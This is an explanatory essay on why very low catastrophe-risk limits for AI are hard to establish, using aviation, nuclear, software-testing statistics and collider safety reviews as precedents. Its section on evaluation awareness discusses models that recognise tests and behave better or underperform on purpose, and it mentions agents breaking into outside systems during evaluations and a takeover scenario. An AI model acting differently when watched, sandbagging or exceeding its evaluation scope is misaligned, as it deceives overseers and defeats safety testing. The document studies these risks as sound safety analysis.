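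The FAA still lets applicants assume that a crew will respond correctly if the warning is recognisable and the workload is not excessive. After the crashes, Congress told the agency to emphasise clear documentation of failure modes and of how quickly pilots respond to them, and the agency did so in its 2024 guidance.

### Why airliners are reliable

Downer (2024), in *Rational Accidents*, argues that nobody can establish in advance the reliability that society expects of airliners. Tests and models always simplify the world, so errors can survive even a rigorous assessment. Yet airliners do appear to achieve that reliability.

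His explanation is that manufacturers change their designs slowly and learn from crashes. A new airliner mostly does what older ones have already done for many millions of hours. When something unforeseen brings an aircraft down, investigators find the cause and manufacturers remove it from later designs. The calculated figures for a new type turn out about right because it so closely resembles aircraft with a long record.

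Commercial flying is far safer than it was in 1929. Downer's *Book Review* (2017) of a study of airline near misses gives 51 fatal commercial crashes that year, about one per million miles flown. At 100 miles an hour, that is one per 10,000 flight hours, a hundred times the accident rate that the British authority assumed for Concorde.

Downer concludes that the success of airliners should make people doubt other technologies for which engineers claim similar reliability. He had already made this argument about reactors in *The Aviation Paradox* (2017). Reactors are few, their designs vary, and serious accidents are too rare to teach engineers much. A calculated failure rate for a reactor therefore deserves less trust than one for an airliner, even if the analysts were equally careful.

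Rushby's account of aviation agrees with much of this. He too credits thorough accident investigations, and he notes that new generations of aircraft arrive 10 to 20 years apart, which gives the standards time to keep up. But he also credits experienced suppliers, a strong safety culture and close checking of whether developers follow the standards. The FAA credits fail-safe design. Airliners have had all of these at once, so no one can tell from their record how much each contributed. Downer's claim that nobody proved the figures beforehand is better supported, since the FAA does not generally accept a calculation alone for catastrophic failures.

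Good practice can also lapse. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight. In *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, Downer called the blowout an anomaly with "ominous implications" because a simple, preventable manufacturing or maintenance error caused it.

### What risk analysts use the figures for

Many risk analysts would concede that the final number is uncertain. They value an assessment mainly for showing where a design is weak and which of two designs is safer. Lewis and his colleagues could therefore endorse the method of WASH-1400 while rejecting some of its calculations.

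In the two-channel example, both channels fail together at a rate of about 5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. Making each channel twice as reliable would halve that rate. Cutting the share of common-cause failures from 5% to 1% would reduce it to about a fifth, and adding a third channel with the same weakness would barely change it. An engineer would therefore work on the common causes first, and this would still be the right choice if every failure rate in the calculation were three times too low.

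The defence is weaker when the calculation leaves something out. An error that affects two designs equally does not change which one looks safer, but an omitted hazard may affect only one of them. A new design is more likely to have hazards that nobody has listed, so a comparison may wrongly favour it over an older one. The defence also does not help a regulator decide whether a design meets a limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁹, because that decision depends on the number itself.

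### What the comparison with AI can assume

Reactor and aircraft makers have to identify how their product could cause a disaster, estimate the probability and defend their assumptions to a regulator. Supporters of an AI limit can fairly cite this practice, but it does not involve proving the probability in advance. Aviation regulators do not even require a failure rate for software, the part of an aircraft most like an AI system, so Russell's demand goes beyond the precedent.

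But AI developers gain little from that exemption. DO-178C replaces the failure rate with written requirements that developers trace through to the code. Nobody specifies a language model's behaviour that way, so its developers could give a regulator neither a failure rate nor the evidence that aviation accepts instead.

AI also lacks the sources that aviation's figures came from. The British authority started from a known accident rate, and there is no such rate for AI catastrophes. Fault trees need parts with known failure rates and a list of the ways failures can combine. "Risk models built from expert judgement" covers whether analysts can build anything similar for AI. AI developers also release new models far more often than every 10 to 20 years, so they gain less experience with each design before the next one arrives.

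Learning from accidents also has a limit, because nobody could learn from one that killed everyone. Aviation became safe through thousands of crashes, and after each one there were still investigators to study it and an industry to correct. AI developers can learn from smaller incidents if they avoid NASA's mistake of treating a near miss as proof of safety.

The reliability of a risk figure depends heavily on how it was produced. Rasmussen's team used failure data and a model of the plant, and the record so far suggests that their estimate was off by a factor of about three. NASA's managers based their figure on neither, and it was off by a factor of more than a thousand. An AI developer who announced a one-in-a-hundred-million risk today, without a model of how the system could fail or data on how often it does, would be in the same position as NASA's managers.

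## Why testing cannot show very low failure rates

The most direct way to learn how often a system fails is to run it many times and count the failures. This requires no fault tree or theory of how the system works, so it is attractive for AI models that nobody fully understands. But lower limits require more tests, and the limits Russell proposes would require more than testers could run.

### The rule of three

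Suppose that a system fails with probability p on each trial, and that the trials are independent. The probability of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n. A tester who has seen n clean trials can ask how large p could be before such a record became surprising. If "surprising" means a chance below 5%, the largest p that still fits the record satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

For small p, (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−np). So np = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, and

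p ≈ 3/n.

After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability is about 3/n, which is known as the **rule of three**. For example, if a commuter was on time on all of the last 100 mornings, the upper bound on the probability of being late is about 3%. For a system that runs continuously, hours replace trials, so the bound after t hours without a failure is about 3/t per hour.

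The bound is lowest when a test has no failures. One failure in n trials raises it to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n. With no failures, requiring 99% confidence instead of 95% raises the bound to about 4.6/n, so the confidence level matters much less than the number of trials.

| Limit | Failure-free exposure needed for a 95% bound |
|---|---|
| Core damage, 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year | 30,000 reactor-years |
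| Catastrophic failure condition, 10⁻⁹ per flight hour | 3 billion hours, or about 342,000 years |
| Russell's limit for AI, 10⁻⁸ a year | 300 million system-years |

Even the loosest of these limits, 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, is hard to show. The world's power reactors have not yet run for 30,000 reactor-years in total, so even a perfect record would not have shown that they meet it.

Running many copies at once shortens the test, and AI models are much easier to copy than aircraft. A developer could in principle collect 300 million system-years by running 300 million copies for a year. But copies do not help if the limit applies to the whole world, because there is only one world to observe.

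Testers also cannot ethically "test to failure", as Navaie points out, when the harm could be on the scale of civilisation. They have to count a harmless substitute, such as an attempt to switch off monitoring inside a simulation, and then estimate separately how often such an attempt would end in catastrophe.

### Debugging and redundancy

Software engineers faced this problem decades before AI developers did. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a program whose probability of failure on a ten-hour mission must be at most 10⁻⁹. A program that just meets this limit fails about once every 10 billion hours, so a tester running one copy would wait 1.14 million years on average to see the first failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would shorten the average wait to 114 years.

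One possible shortcut is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from six experimental programs. The first program failed on 98% of inputs after testers had removed one bug, and on 0.08% after they had removed six. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target once testers had removed 23 bugs, but finding the 23rd would take 340,000 years. For the other five programs, finding the last bug that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

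Testing finds frequent bugs early and leaves rare ones behind. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. They add that a repair can introduce a new fault, so a tester who wants high confidence in the repaired program has to run it for a long time again.

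Redundancy could help testers show very low failure rates if the redundant versions fail independently. Suppose that three teams write the same program separately, that each version fails once in a million runs, and that the computer takes a majority vote. With independence, two or more versions fail together about three times in 10¹² runs, or about 10⁻⁸ per hour at one run a second. Testers would only have to check the one-in-a-million rate for each version. Butler and Finelli calculate that without independence, the hourly failure probability could be anywhere from zero to about 1%.

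Separately written programs do not fail independently. Knight and Leveson commissioned 27 versions of one program, ran them on a million inputs, and found that versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. The programmers may make similar mistakes, and Littlewood and Strigini add that versions can fail together because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, that each of two versions fails on a random tenth of these, independently of the other, and that neither ever fails on the rest. Each version then fails on one input in 1,000. If their failures were independent across all inputs, both would fail on one in a million, but in this example both fail on one in 10,000. A developer who uses one language model to check another has the same problem if both models find the same requests hard.

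Testers also cannot confirm that versions fail independently by watching for joint failures. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two versions fail together once in 10 million hours. A test lasting 100 years would probably show no joint failure. An engineer who took this as proof of independence would calculate a failure rate more than 300 times too low.

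Butler and Finelli identify an exception for systems that seldom have to act and can be tested quickly. If such a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, their estimate of the testing time falls from a million years to 1.3 years. An emergency shutdown system might qualify, provided that the simulated emergencies resemble real ones.

### What prior belief can add

Testers usually know something about a program before they test it, for example that it comes from an experienced team whose earlier products worked well. Bayesian statistics can take this knowledge into account. The tester states a prior, a probability distribution that expresses their beliefs about the failure rate before the test, and then updates it with the results.

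Littlewood and Strigini used this approach to ask how much a clean record adds. For a tester with no prior knowledge, the chance that a program with t₀ failure-free hours behind it will run for another t hours without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, the program has an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without failure and about a one-in-a-million chance of running another billion. A strong prior belief that the program is reliable improves these odds, but then the confidence comes from that belief. Someone who wants an even chance of a million failure-free hours after testing for only a thousand essentially has to believe in the million-hour figure before testing.

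A good track record does not justify such a strong belief. If a development method has produced n products and all of them met the target, the chance that the next one will is (n + 1)/(n + 2), again assuming no prior knowledge. After ten successes, the eleventh product still has about an 8% chance of missing the target. Even this is probably optimistic, because it assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and nobody has a good measure of similarity between programs.

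Assessors using this approach rarely have a whole distribution in mind, and the shape they choose can determine the answer. **Conservative Bayesian inference** addresses this weakness by having them state only the few beliefs they can defend. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) explains that the method then takes the least favourable result from all the priors that fit those beliefs.

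For example, suppose that an assessor is 90% sure before any test that a program has no errors and will never fail, and has no view about the other 10%. The target is 10⁻⁹ per hour. In the worst case, the remaining 10% all sits just above the target, where testing is least likely to reveal it. After t clean hours, the assessor's confidence that the program meets the target is then

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × e^(−t/10⁹)).

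Reaching 95% takes about 750 million hours, or 85,000 years. This is a quarter of what the rule of three requires and still hopeless.

The method is more useful for predicting a limited period of use. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako (2025) derives worst-case probabilities that software will keep running without failure. In the example above, a program that has run for a year without failure has at least a 97% chance of doing so for another year. A tester who started with no prior knowledge of the program would put the chance at 50%. A regulator could use these probabilities to approve a system for a short period and extend the approval as its failure-free record grows.

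But the improvement depends on the 90%, which someone has to justify. That may be possible for a short program that other engineers have checked line by line. A similar belief about a language model seems hard to defend, since testers regularly see such models misbehave. Self-driving cars have a much narrower job, yet in 2019 Flynn and colleagues used conservative Bayesian inference to identify circumstances in which road testing cannot show that they are as safe as required.

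### How open-ended systems break the assumptions

The rule of three also depends on assumptions about the trials. Engineers can often make these roughly true for a flight-control program, but developers of general-purpose AI cannot.

Test trials have to be drawn from the conditions in which the system will be used. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program's reliability is specific to its environment, and that nobody knows how to convert a failure rate measured in one environment into a rate for another. A flight-control program receives a limited set of sensor readings, and engineers know roughly what flights look like. A general-purpose AI agent is **open-ended**, meaning nobody can list its tasks, surroundings and possible actions in advance. According to Navaie, no test programme for such a system can "close the denominator of the failure probability". The denominator is the full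 set of situations in which the system will be used, and testers cannot draw a fair sample from it if nobody can say what it includes.

Small differences between tests and use can matter a lot. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites work by Stanovsky and colleagues in which minor changes to the form of a harmful request that kept its meaning made leading models switch between refusing and complying 5 to 20% of the time.

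Testers may not control the conditions of the test. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had broken into outside organisations' systems during security evaluations. The agents' surroundings and actions went beyond the testers' plans, so counting successes and failures on the planned tasks would have missed the most important event.

A developer can partly solve the problem by sampling from real conversations instead, but only once the system is in use, and the sample represents only what users do now. If people later give the same model control of a bank account or a laboratory, those conversations would provide little evidence about the new risk.

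The system also has to stay the same during testing. Butler and Finelli note that a failure probability that changes over time would take even more testing to measure, because testers would have to estimate it separately for each moment of interest. AI developers retrain their models and connect them to new tools, and testers have to start over after every substantial change. A developer that replaces its model every six months would need to run 600 million copies continuously to collect 300 million system-years on each version.

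Copies of one model share the same weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so running a million copies is not like running a million independent systems. One unusual event, such as a piece of news that reaches every copy on the same day, could make them all fail at once. Similar tests are not independent either. Suppose a developer runs a million tests, made up of 1,000 small variations on each of 1,000 scenarios. If the variations on a scenario always succeed or fail together, the developer has only 1,000 independent trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3% rather than the 0.0003% that a million independent trials would give.

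Random testing also measures how often ordinary use leads to failure, whereas an attacker looks for failures. If one prompt in a billion makes a model give dangerous help, testers who try 10 million random prompts have a 99% chance of missing it. An attacker who finds that prompt can use it every time and share it with others. The failure rate therefore depends on the number and skill of the people looking, which are not properties of the model. Aviation and nuclear figures exclude sabotage, but an AI limit that did so would omit one of the main ways a catastrophe might happen.

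### Systems that can recognise a test

Unlike a valve, a language model might perform better while it is being tested, because it can often tell a test from real use. Researchers call this ability **evaluation awareness**, and they usually measure it by having another model search the first model's written reasoning for remarks such as "this looks like a test".

In 2025 Schoen and colleagues, at OpenAI and Apollo Research (a group that tests models for deception), studied covert actions, in which a model secretly does something it should not. They found that reasoning about being evaluated made these actions less frequent, according to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026). Some of the apparent benefit of training against covert actions may therefore have come from models recognising the tests. Schoen and colleagues also found that models mentioned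 evaluation more often as reinforcement learning went on, even when that training was meant only to improve their abilities.

Results from 2026 suggest that a model's written reasoning is a poor guide to what it recognises. When the UK AI Security Institute asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 after each interaction whether it had been a test, the model identified tests in 45.5% of cases, compared with 12.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. Yet unprompted mentions of testing fell from 11.0% for Opus 4.5 to 2.3% for Opus 4.6. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026), which reports these figures, concludes that a falling rate of mentions cannot show whether a model recognises fewer tests or has merely stopped writing about them.

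Examining a model's internal state does not yet reliably show whether it recognises a test. Heidari and colleagues found internal signals in six models that distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones better than chance, but on individual prompts these signals barely predicted whether the model would mention a test. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to add a particular symbol to its answer when it recognised a test, without mentioning this recognition in its reasoning. They tried three families of methods for reading the model's internal state, but none reliably predicted when the symbol would appear, even though Donnelly and colleagues considered the setting easy in several respects.

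Evidence on how far awareness changes behaviour is mixed:

- *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an Anthropic experiment in which researchers suppressed awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5. In some scenarios designed to tempt the model, it then became more likely to misbehave.
- Aranguri and Bloom found that spoken awareness made the model Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests on a safety test, according to Heidari and colleagues.
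- Knecht and colleagues found that spoken awareness had little effect on the answers of open-weight reasoning models.
- *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites work by Sheshadri and colleagues in which only 5 of 25 models had a "compliance gap" above 1%, meaning that they complied with requests at different rates depending on whether they seemed to be under observation.
- Anthropic reported "only modest behavioral effects" in Claude Opus 4.8 but called the trend worth watching.

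These results are much more reassuring about roughly how a model behaves than about whether its failure rate is as low as one in a hundred million, because a difference too small to show up in a 1% comparison could be a million times that limit.

A model's ability to recognise tests weakens the bound by an amount that depends on which tests it recognises. Suppose it recognises 45.5% of them, chosen at random, and always behaves well on those. If the tester discards them and applies the rule of three to the rest, the bound rises by a factor of only about 1.8. But the tests that offer a real chance to do harm may be the easiest to recognise. If the model recognises all of those and behaves well only for that reason, a clean record puts no bound on how often it would do harm in the same situations outside a test.

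Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned testing so often that the results would have been unreliable.

### What tests can support

Defenders of testing can accept these limits and still say that tests support useful claims. For example, tests are good at finding common failures. If a system fails on average once in 1,000 uses, 3,000 representative trials have a 95% chance of producing at least one failure. A developer who finds and fixes such failures makes the system safer, even if nobody can say how safe it is.

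Tests can establish moderate reliability, and engineers can design the rest of a system to need no more than that. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines under which nobody could assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. About 30,000 representative demands without a failure would support that figure. A nuclear plant then needs separate protections to reduce the total risk. AI developers could likewise use simple controls that are separate from the model, though they would have to show that whatever makes the model fail would not also make the controls fail.

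Levy and Perl propose that regulators certify AI systems statistically. A regulator would set an acceptable failure probability and define the inputs to which it applies, and a tool would then use samples to calculate an upper bound on the system's failure probability. Their example is an automatic braking system, whose job is narrow enough to make this plausible. But they exclude deliberate attacks and acknowledge that the result depends on how testers choose the samples. Part of the calculation also relies on Hoeffding's inequality, a general formula for sampling error, which requires more than 10¹⁸ samples to reach a margin of one in a billion at 95% confidence. Methods that extrapolate from the sample to rarer failures need fewer samples but more assumptions (see "Estimating rare failures from samples of model behaviour").

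Navaie also wants stricter evidence for more serious harms, but rejects a numerical target, partly because AI systems have no stable pattern of behaviour over time.

The most useful claim testing can support may be that a model lacks a dangerous ability. If a model repeatedly fails at the easier steps of making a weapon, even with good tools and expert help, it very probably cannot complete the whole task. This conclusion doesn't require a billion trials, because it is about what the model can do at its best rather than how often it does something rare. But testers have to try hard to bring out the ability, and rule out that the model recognised the test and underperformed on purpose.

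Such a claim expires as abilities grow. If an ability doubles every D months and becomes dangerous at k times its present level, the time left is

D × log₂ k.

Suppose a model can complete two-hour tasks, danger begins at 16-hour tasks, and the length of task that new models can complete doubles every four months. A new model would then reach the danger level after three doublings, or one year. It would take 21 months if each doubling took seven months, and only one doubling if danger began at four-hour tasks. The claim that the original model is below the danger level may hold for longer, but users can sometimes extend what a model can do by giving it better tools or further training.

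"What developers' empirical safety evidence supports" examines safety cases which argue that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous ability. Once a model has the ability, its developer has to argue that the model will not use it or that other safeguards will stop the harm. Both arguments depend on how often something fails, which testing cannot establish when the rate is very low.

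## Calculated probabilities for a catastrophe that has never happened

Nobody can measure how often a catastrophe happens if the first one would leave no one to record it, so any bound on its probability has to be calculated. Physicists have attempted this at least twice, for the first nuclear explosions and for two large particle colliders. They understood their subject far better than AI researchers understand theirs, but critics still found mistakes in their reasoning about the risk.

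### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In 1942 a small group of physicists met at Berkeley to discuss atomic bombs, and Edward Teller asked what an explosion would do to the air. A fission bomb is hot enough to fuse light nuclei. If nitrogen nuclei in the air fused, the energy released might heat the surrounding air enough to continue the reaction until the whole atmosphere had burned. Hans Bethe, who later led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, worked on the problem. He recalled finding such a reaction "incredibly unlikely" in an interview published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* (Horgan, 2015).

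Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the full calculation in the Los Alamos report LA-602. Hot air would gain energy from fusion and lose it as radiation, so the reaction could spread only if the gains exceeded the losses. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so the three physicists made the most dangerous assumption, that nuclei reacted whenever they touched. The losses were still larger at every temperature. The margin was small at the highest temperatures, but heating enough air that far would have taken much bigger bombs than anyone was then planning.

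The guarantee depended on the physics being right and included no probability. The report ends by conceding that "some other less simple mode of burning" might sustain itself, and it calls for more work because the argument was complex and lacked good experimental support. According to the nuclear history blog Restricted Data, the report dates from August 1946, a year after the Trinity test, and it is unclear whether the physicists had used exactly the same reasoning before the test.

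In 1979 two scientists at the Livermore laboratory, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, calculated what it would take to ignite a nuclear fusion reaction in the oceans. As Restricted Data recounts, the water would need twenty times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen) as it has, and the bomb would need a yield of 20 million megatons. This result is more reassuring than simply stating that ignition is impossible, because it shows how wrong the inputs would have to be for ignition to occur.

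### "Three in a million"

The best-known number from this episode probably did not come from a calculation. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported an interview with Arthur Compton, Oppenheimer's superior in 1942. By her account, Compton had decided to stop the project if the chance of destroying the world was above three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent found nothing in LA-602 that would yield such a figure. Some later accounts, including Horgan's, give the figure as one in three million, nine times smaller.

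Bethe wrote that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton. When Kent asked him about the number in 2000, through an intermediary, Bethe suggested instead that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head". Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* adds that many of Buck's quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word, so it is uncertain how much of the interview took place. Kent thinks Compton probably did give the number, since Compton apparently never corrected Buck's article.

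Tegmark named his "Compton constant" after this story, but the story is a poor precedent for calculating the probability of a catastrophe. The physicists who did the work concluded that ignition could not happen, and Bethe later wrote that it "is not a matter of probabilities".

### The collider reviews

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. Its safety reviewers, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, considered three ways it might destroy the Earth:

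- A collision might create a black hole that swallowed the planet.
- It might trigger **vacuum decay**, in which empty space drops to a lower energy state and the change spreads at the speed of light.
- It might create a **strangelet**, a hypothetical lump of matter containing strange quarks. A stable strangelet with a negative charge could absorb one nucleus after another until it had consumed the Earth.

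The reviewers thought that established theory ruled out all three. They also had natural evidence, because cosmic rays (fast particles from space) have been causing similar collisions for billions of years. For vacuum decay, they cited an estimate that about 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions had already occurred close enough for any resulting decay to have reached us. RHIC would add about 2 × 10¹¹, which gives a bound of

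2 × 10¹¹ ÷ 10⁴⁷ = 2 × 10⁻³⁶.

The risk from strangelets was harder to bound, because the Moon's survival under constant cosmic-ray bombardment does not rule it out. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999) pointed out in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* that a strangelet produced when a cosmic ray hits the Moon might move so fast that it would break up before it could stop, while one produced by two beams meeting head-on might be slow enough to survive. They looked instead at cosmic rays that collide with each other in space, where slow strangelets would drift into newly forming stars and eventually blow them up. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per thousand years in each galaxy, which limits how often this can happen.

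| Scenario | Evidence | Bound for ten years of RHIC |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuum decay | Past cosmic-ray collisions | 2 × 10⁻³⁶ |
| Strangelet, least cautious assumptions | Survival of the Moon | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Strangelet, most cautious assumptions | Survival of the Moon | 10⁻⁵ |
| Strangelet, fast destruction | Rate of supernovae | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Strangelet, slow destruction | Rate of supernovae | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |

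The two Moon bounds differ by a factor of 500,000 because they are based on different assumptions about how strangelets would form and behave. The supernova bounds don't cover a strangelet that decays after a millionth of a second, which would never reach a star but might last long enough to do harm on Earth. Jaffe and colleagues wrote that no limit is possible if one allows "arbitrarily poor physics assumptions".

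The Moon bounds are also looser than they look. Kent points out that they are set at the level of risk at which the Moon would have had a 37% chance of surviving. By the rule of three, a 95% confidence bound would be three times higher.

CERN's reviewers relied even more on evidence from nature for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC). In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) estimated that cosmic-ray collisions across the visible universe had already equalled 10³¹ complete LHC programmes. They gave several layers of argument that black holes would not be a danger. Theory predicts that tiny black holes evaporate at once, though no experiment has directly confirmed this. If they did not evaporate, most would be electrically charged, and cosmic rays would already have left billions of them inside the Earth and the Sun. If they were neutral, dense stars would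 have trapped them and would no longer exist.

### Kent's criticism

Kent objected that RHIC's defenders had called the bounds safe without first asking how low a bound would have to be, though he did not claim that RHIC was dangerous. In the first version of their review, the Brookhaven team described a bound of about 1 in 10,000 on the probability of destroying the Earth as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". They withdrew such remarks after Kent's criticism and declined to say what level was acceptable. By then the laboratory had already used the original version to reassure the public, and Kent knew of no attempt to seek approval again.

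Dar and colleagues wrote that RHIC would be safe to run for 500 million years. But their upper bound on the risk of catastrophe was 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, which adds up to 1 over that period, so it does not rule out near-certain destruction.

Kent multiplied the bounds on the probability of catastrophe by the world population, which was about 6 billion at the time. The main supernova bound allows 2 × 10⁻⁸ × 6 × 10⁹ = 120 expected deaths, and the most cautious Moon bound allows 60,000. He argued that no government would have approved RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 people, so the supernova bound alone could not justify running it. Both figures are upper limits, and the true risk may be zero, but someone who relies only on a bound has to be willing to go ahead even if the true risk is that high.

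He then compared the bounds with British rules for nuclear waste, which allow an annual risk of at most about one in a million of killing a handful of people. Scaling that standard up to the whole population gives a limit of 10⁻¹⁵ a year, before counting future generations. Russell's limit for AI, 10⁻⁸ a year, is ten million times looser. With 8 billion people alive, it allows 80 expected deaths a year.

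Kent accepted that the benefits of an experiment might justify some risk. But its supporters would then have to argue that the benefits were worth the risk, rather than call the risk negligible. He wanted society to agree on acceptable levels of risk in advance, with the participation of experts who had no stake in the experiment.

### When the calculation itself may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, made a more general objection. A calculated probability applies only if the argument behind it is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. Then

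P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A).

Suppose that a safety review calculates a risk of 10⁻⁹, that it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a serious mistake, and that the catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening if it does. The total is

10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻² × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁹ + 10⁻⁵ ≈ 10⁻⁵.

That is 10,000 times the calculated risk, and 99.99% of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. Refining the calculation until it gives 10⁻¹² would barely change the total, but making a serious mistake ten times less likely would cut the total to about a tenth.

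This **model uncertainty** matters mainly for very small probabilities. If the review had calculated a 10% risk, the same chance of a mistake would hardly affect the result.

A one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious mistake is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. They divide mistakes into three kinds:

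- **Calculation.** Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1 to 2% of the time, although lives depend on the arithmetic.
- **Model.** In 1954 the Castle Bravo bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, because its Los Alamos designers had neglected reactions involving lithium-7.
- **Theory.** Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, before anyone knew that radioactivity heats it from within.

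The collider reviews also gave too much weight to the Earth's survival as evidence of safety. Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2005 that people can only observe that their own planet has survived, however dangerous the laws of physics are. Their corrected bound on the risk was still very low, under 10⁻¹² a year, but RHIC had been running for five years before anyone fixed the argument.

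One objection to this reasoning is that a mistake could also mean the true risk is lower. But if the calculated risk is 10⁻⁹, the true risk can be at most 10⁻⁹ lower, while it could be far higher. Another objection is that the reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way for this to happen, so *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to cause a disaster.

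### The test for an AI bound

To support a limit L, a safety argument has to satisfy

P(not A) × P(X|not A) < L,

however small a risk it calculates. Take Russell's limit of 10⁻⁸ for one year. If a system would have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe that year should its safety argument be wrong, the chance of a serious mistake must be below one in a million. That is a thousand times better than the error rate in the example above.

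Someone who thinks AI is fairly safe can accept a weaker safety argument. A sceptic about AI risk who puts the risk without the argument at one in a thousand over 20 years, or about 5 × 10⁻⁵ a year, needs the chance that the argument is wrong to be below about one in 5,000. People therefore disagree about how good a safety argument must be partly because they disagree about how dangerous AI would be without one.

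A developer can lower the product by limiting what the system could do if the argument failed, or by adding more arguments. If three independent arguments each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, the chance of all three being wrong would be one in a billion. But real arguments can share a mistake, just as redundant aircraft parts can share a cause of failure. If 1% of the mistakes in any one argument also invalidated the other two, the chance of all three failing would be about one in 100,000. Kent raises this problem of shared mistakes about RHIC, where the cosmic-ray bounds relied partly on the theory they were meant to back up.

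### What the physicists had

The physicists started from a settled theory. Restricted Data quotes the Manhattan Project's official history, which describes the electrical forces of the nucleus as "among the best understood phenomena of modern physics". Those forces were essential to the ignition calculation. AI researchers have no comparable theory for predicting from a model's weights how it will behave in a new situation.

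The physicists also knew that the danger rose with nitrogen's reactivity, so they could be cautious by assuming the highest plausible value. An AI developer often cannot tell which assumption is cautious. For example, further training might make a model safer, or only better at recognising tests.

AI also has no equivalent of cosmic rays, because no natural process has been producing advanced AI systems for billions of years while the Earth survived. Ordinary use of today's models is a poor substitute, because the concern is about systems that can do things today's models cannot.

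The collider reviewers did not convince everyone. Ord and colleagues supposed that society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC and that its safety case had only a one-in-10,000 chance of a serious flaw. To stay within that limit, the chance of disaster if the case were flawed would have to be below 0.15%, and they saw no substantive argument that it was. An AI developer with a weaker theory and no natural evidence would find it much harder to defend a bound of 10⁻⁸.

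### The burden on people who warn of catastrophe

Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* uses Trinity to support the opposite side, arguing that people who warn of AI catastrophe should meet the standard that the physicists met. Teller's worry involved particular nuclei and a known release of energy, so Bethe could check it. The article objects that once extinction is a possible outcome, almost any sacrifice to prevent it seems justified, although the severity of an outcome "tells us little about its probability". Its example is Dario Amodei's warning in September 2026 that AI agents acting together might seize control of a large part of the internet in as little as six months to a year.

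This is a fair criticism of estimates such as a 25% chance of catastrophe, which nobody can check unless the person giving them explains how the catastrophe would happen. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) answers that risk managers often have only imprecise expert judgements, and must use them because doing nothing is also a choice. The paper may be right that such judgements can justify precautions, but they cannot show whether a system meets a limit of 10⁻⁸.

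The objection is weaker against the demand that developers prove their systems safe. Teller needed only to suggest a plausible mechanism for ignition, not show that it was likely, before his colleagues tried to show that the reaction could not spread. The same threshold applies in the pencil example, where the pencil needs no safety proof because nobody can suggest how it would destroy the world.

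Working out the mechanism behind Amodei's warning would mean showing that agents can break into computers, copy themselves, and keep control while defenders try to remove them. The break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 are evidence that agents can break into computers, but they do not show that agents could hold much of the internet against a determined response.

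## Estimating rare failures from samples of model behaviour

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to one query in a billion. At one billion queries a day, it would give one harmful answer a day on average, with a 63% chance of at least one on any given day. ChatGPT reportedly receives over 2.5 billion messages a day, as Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) note in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. By the rule of three, a tester who only counts failures would need about three billion trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than one in a billion.

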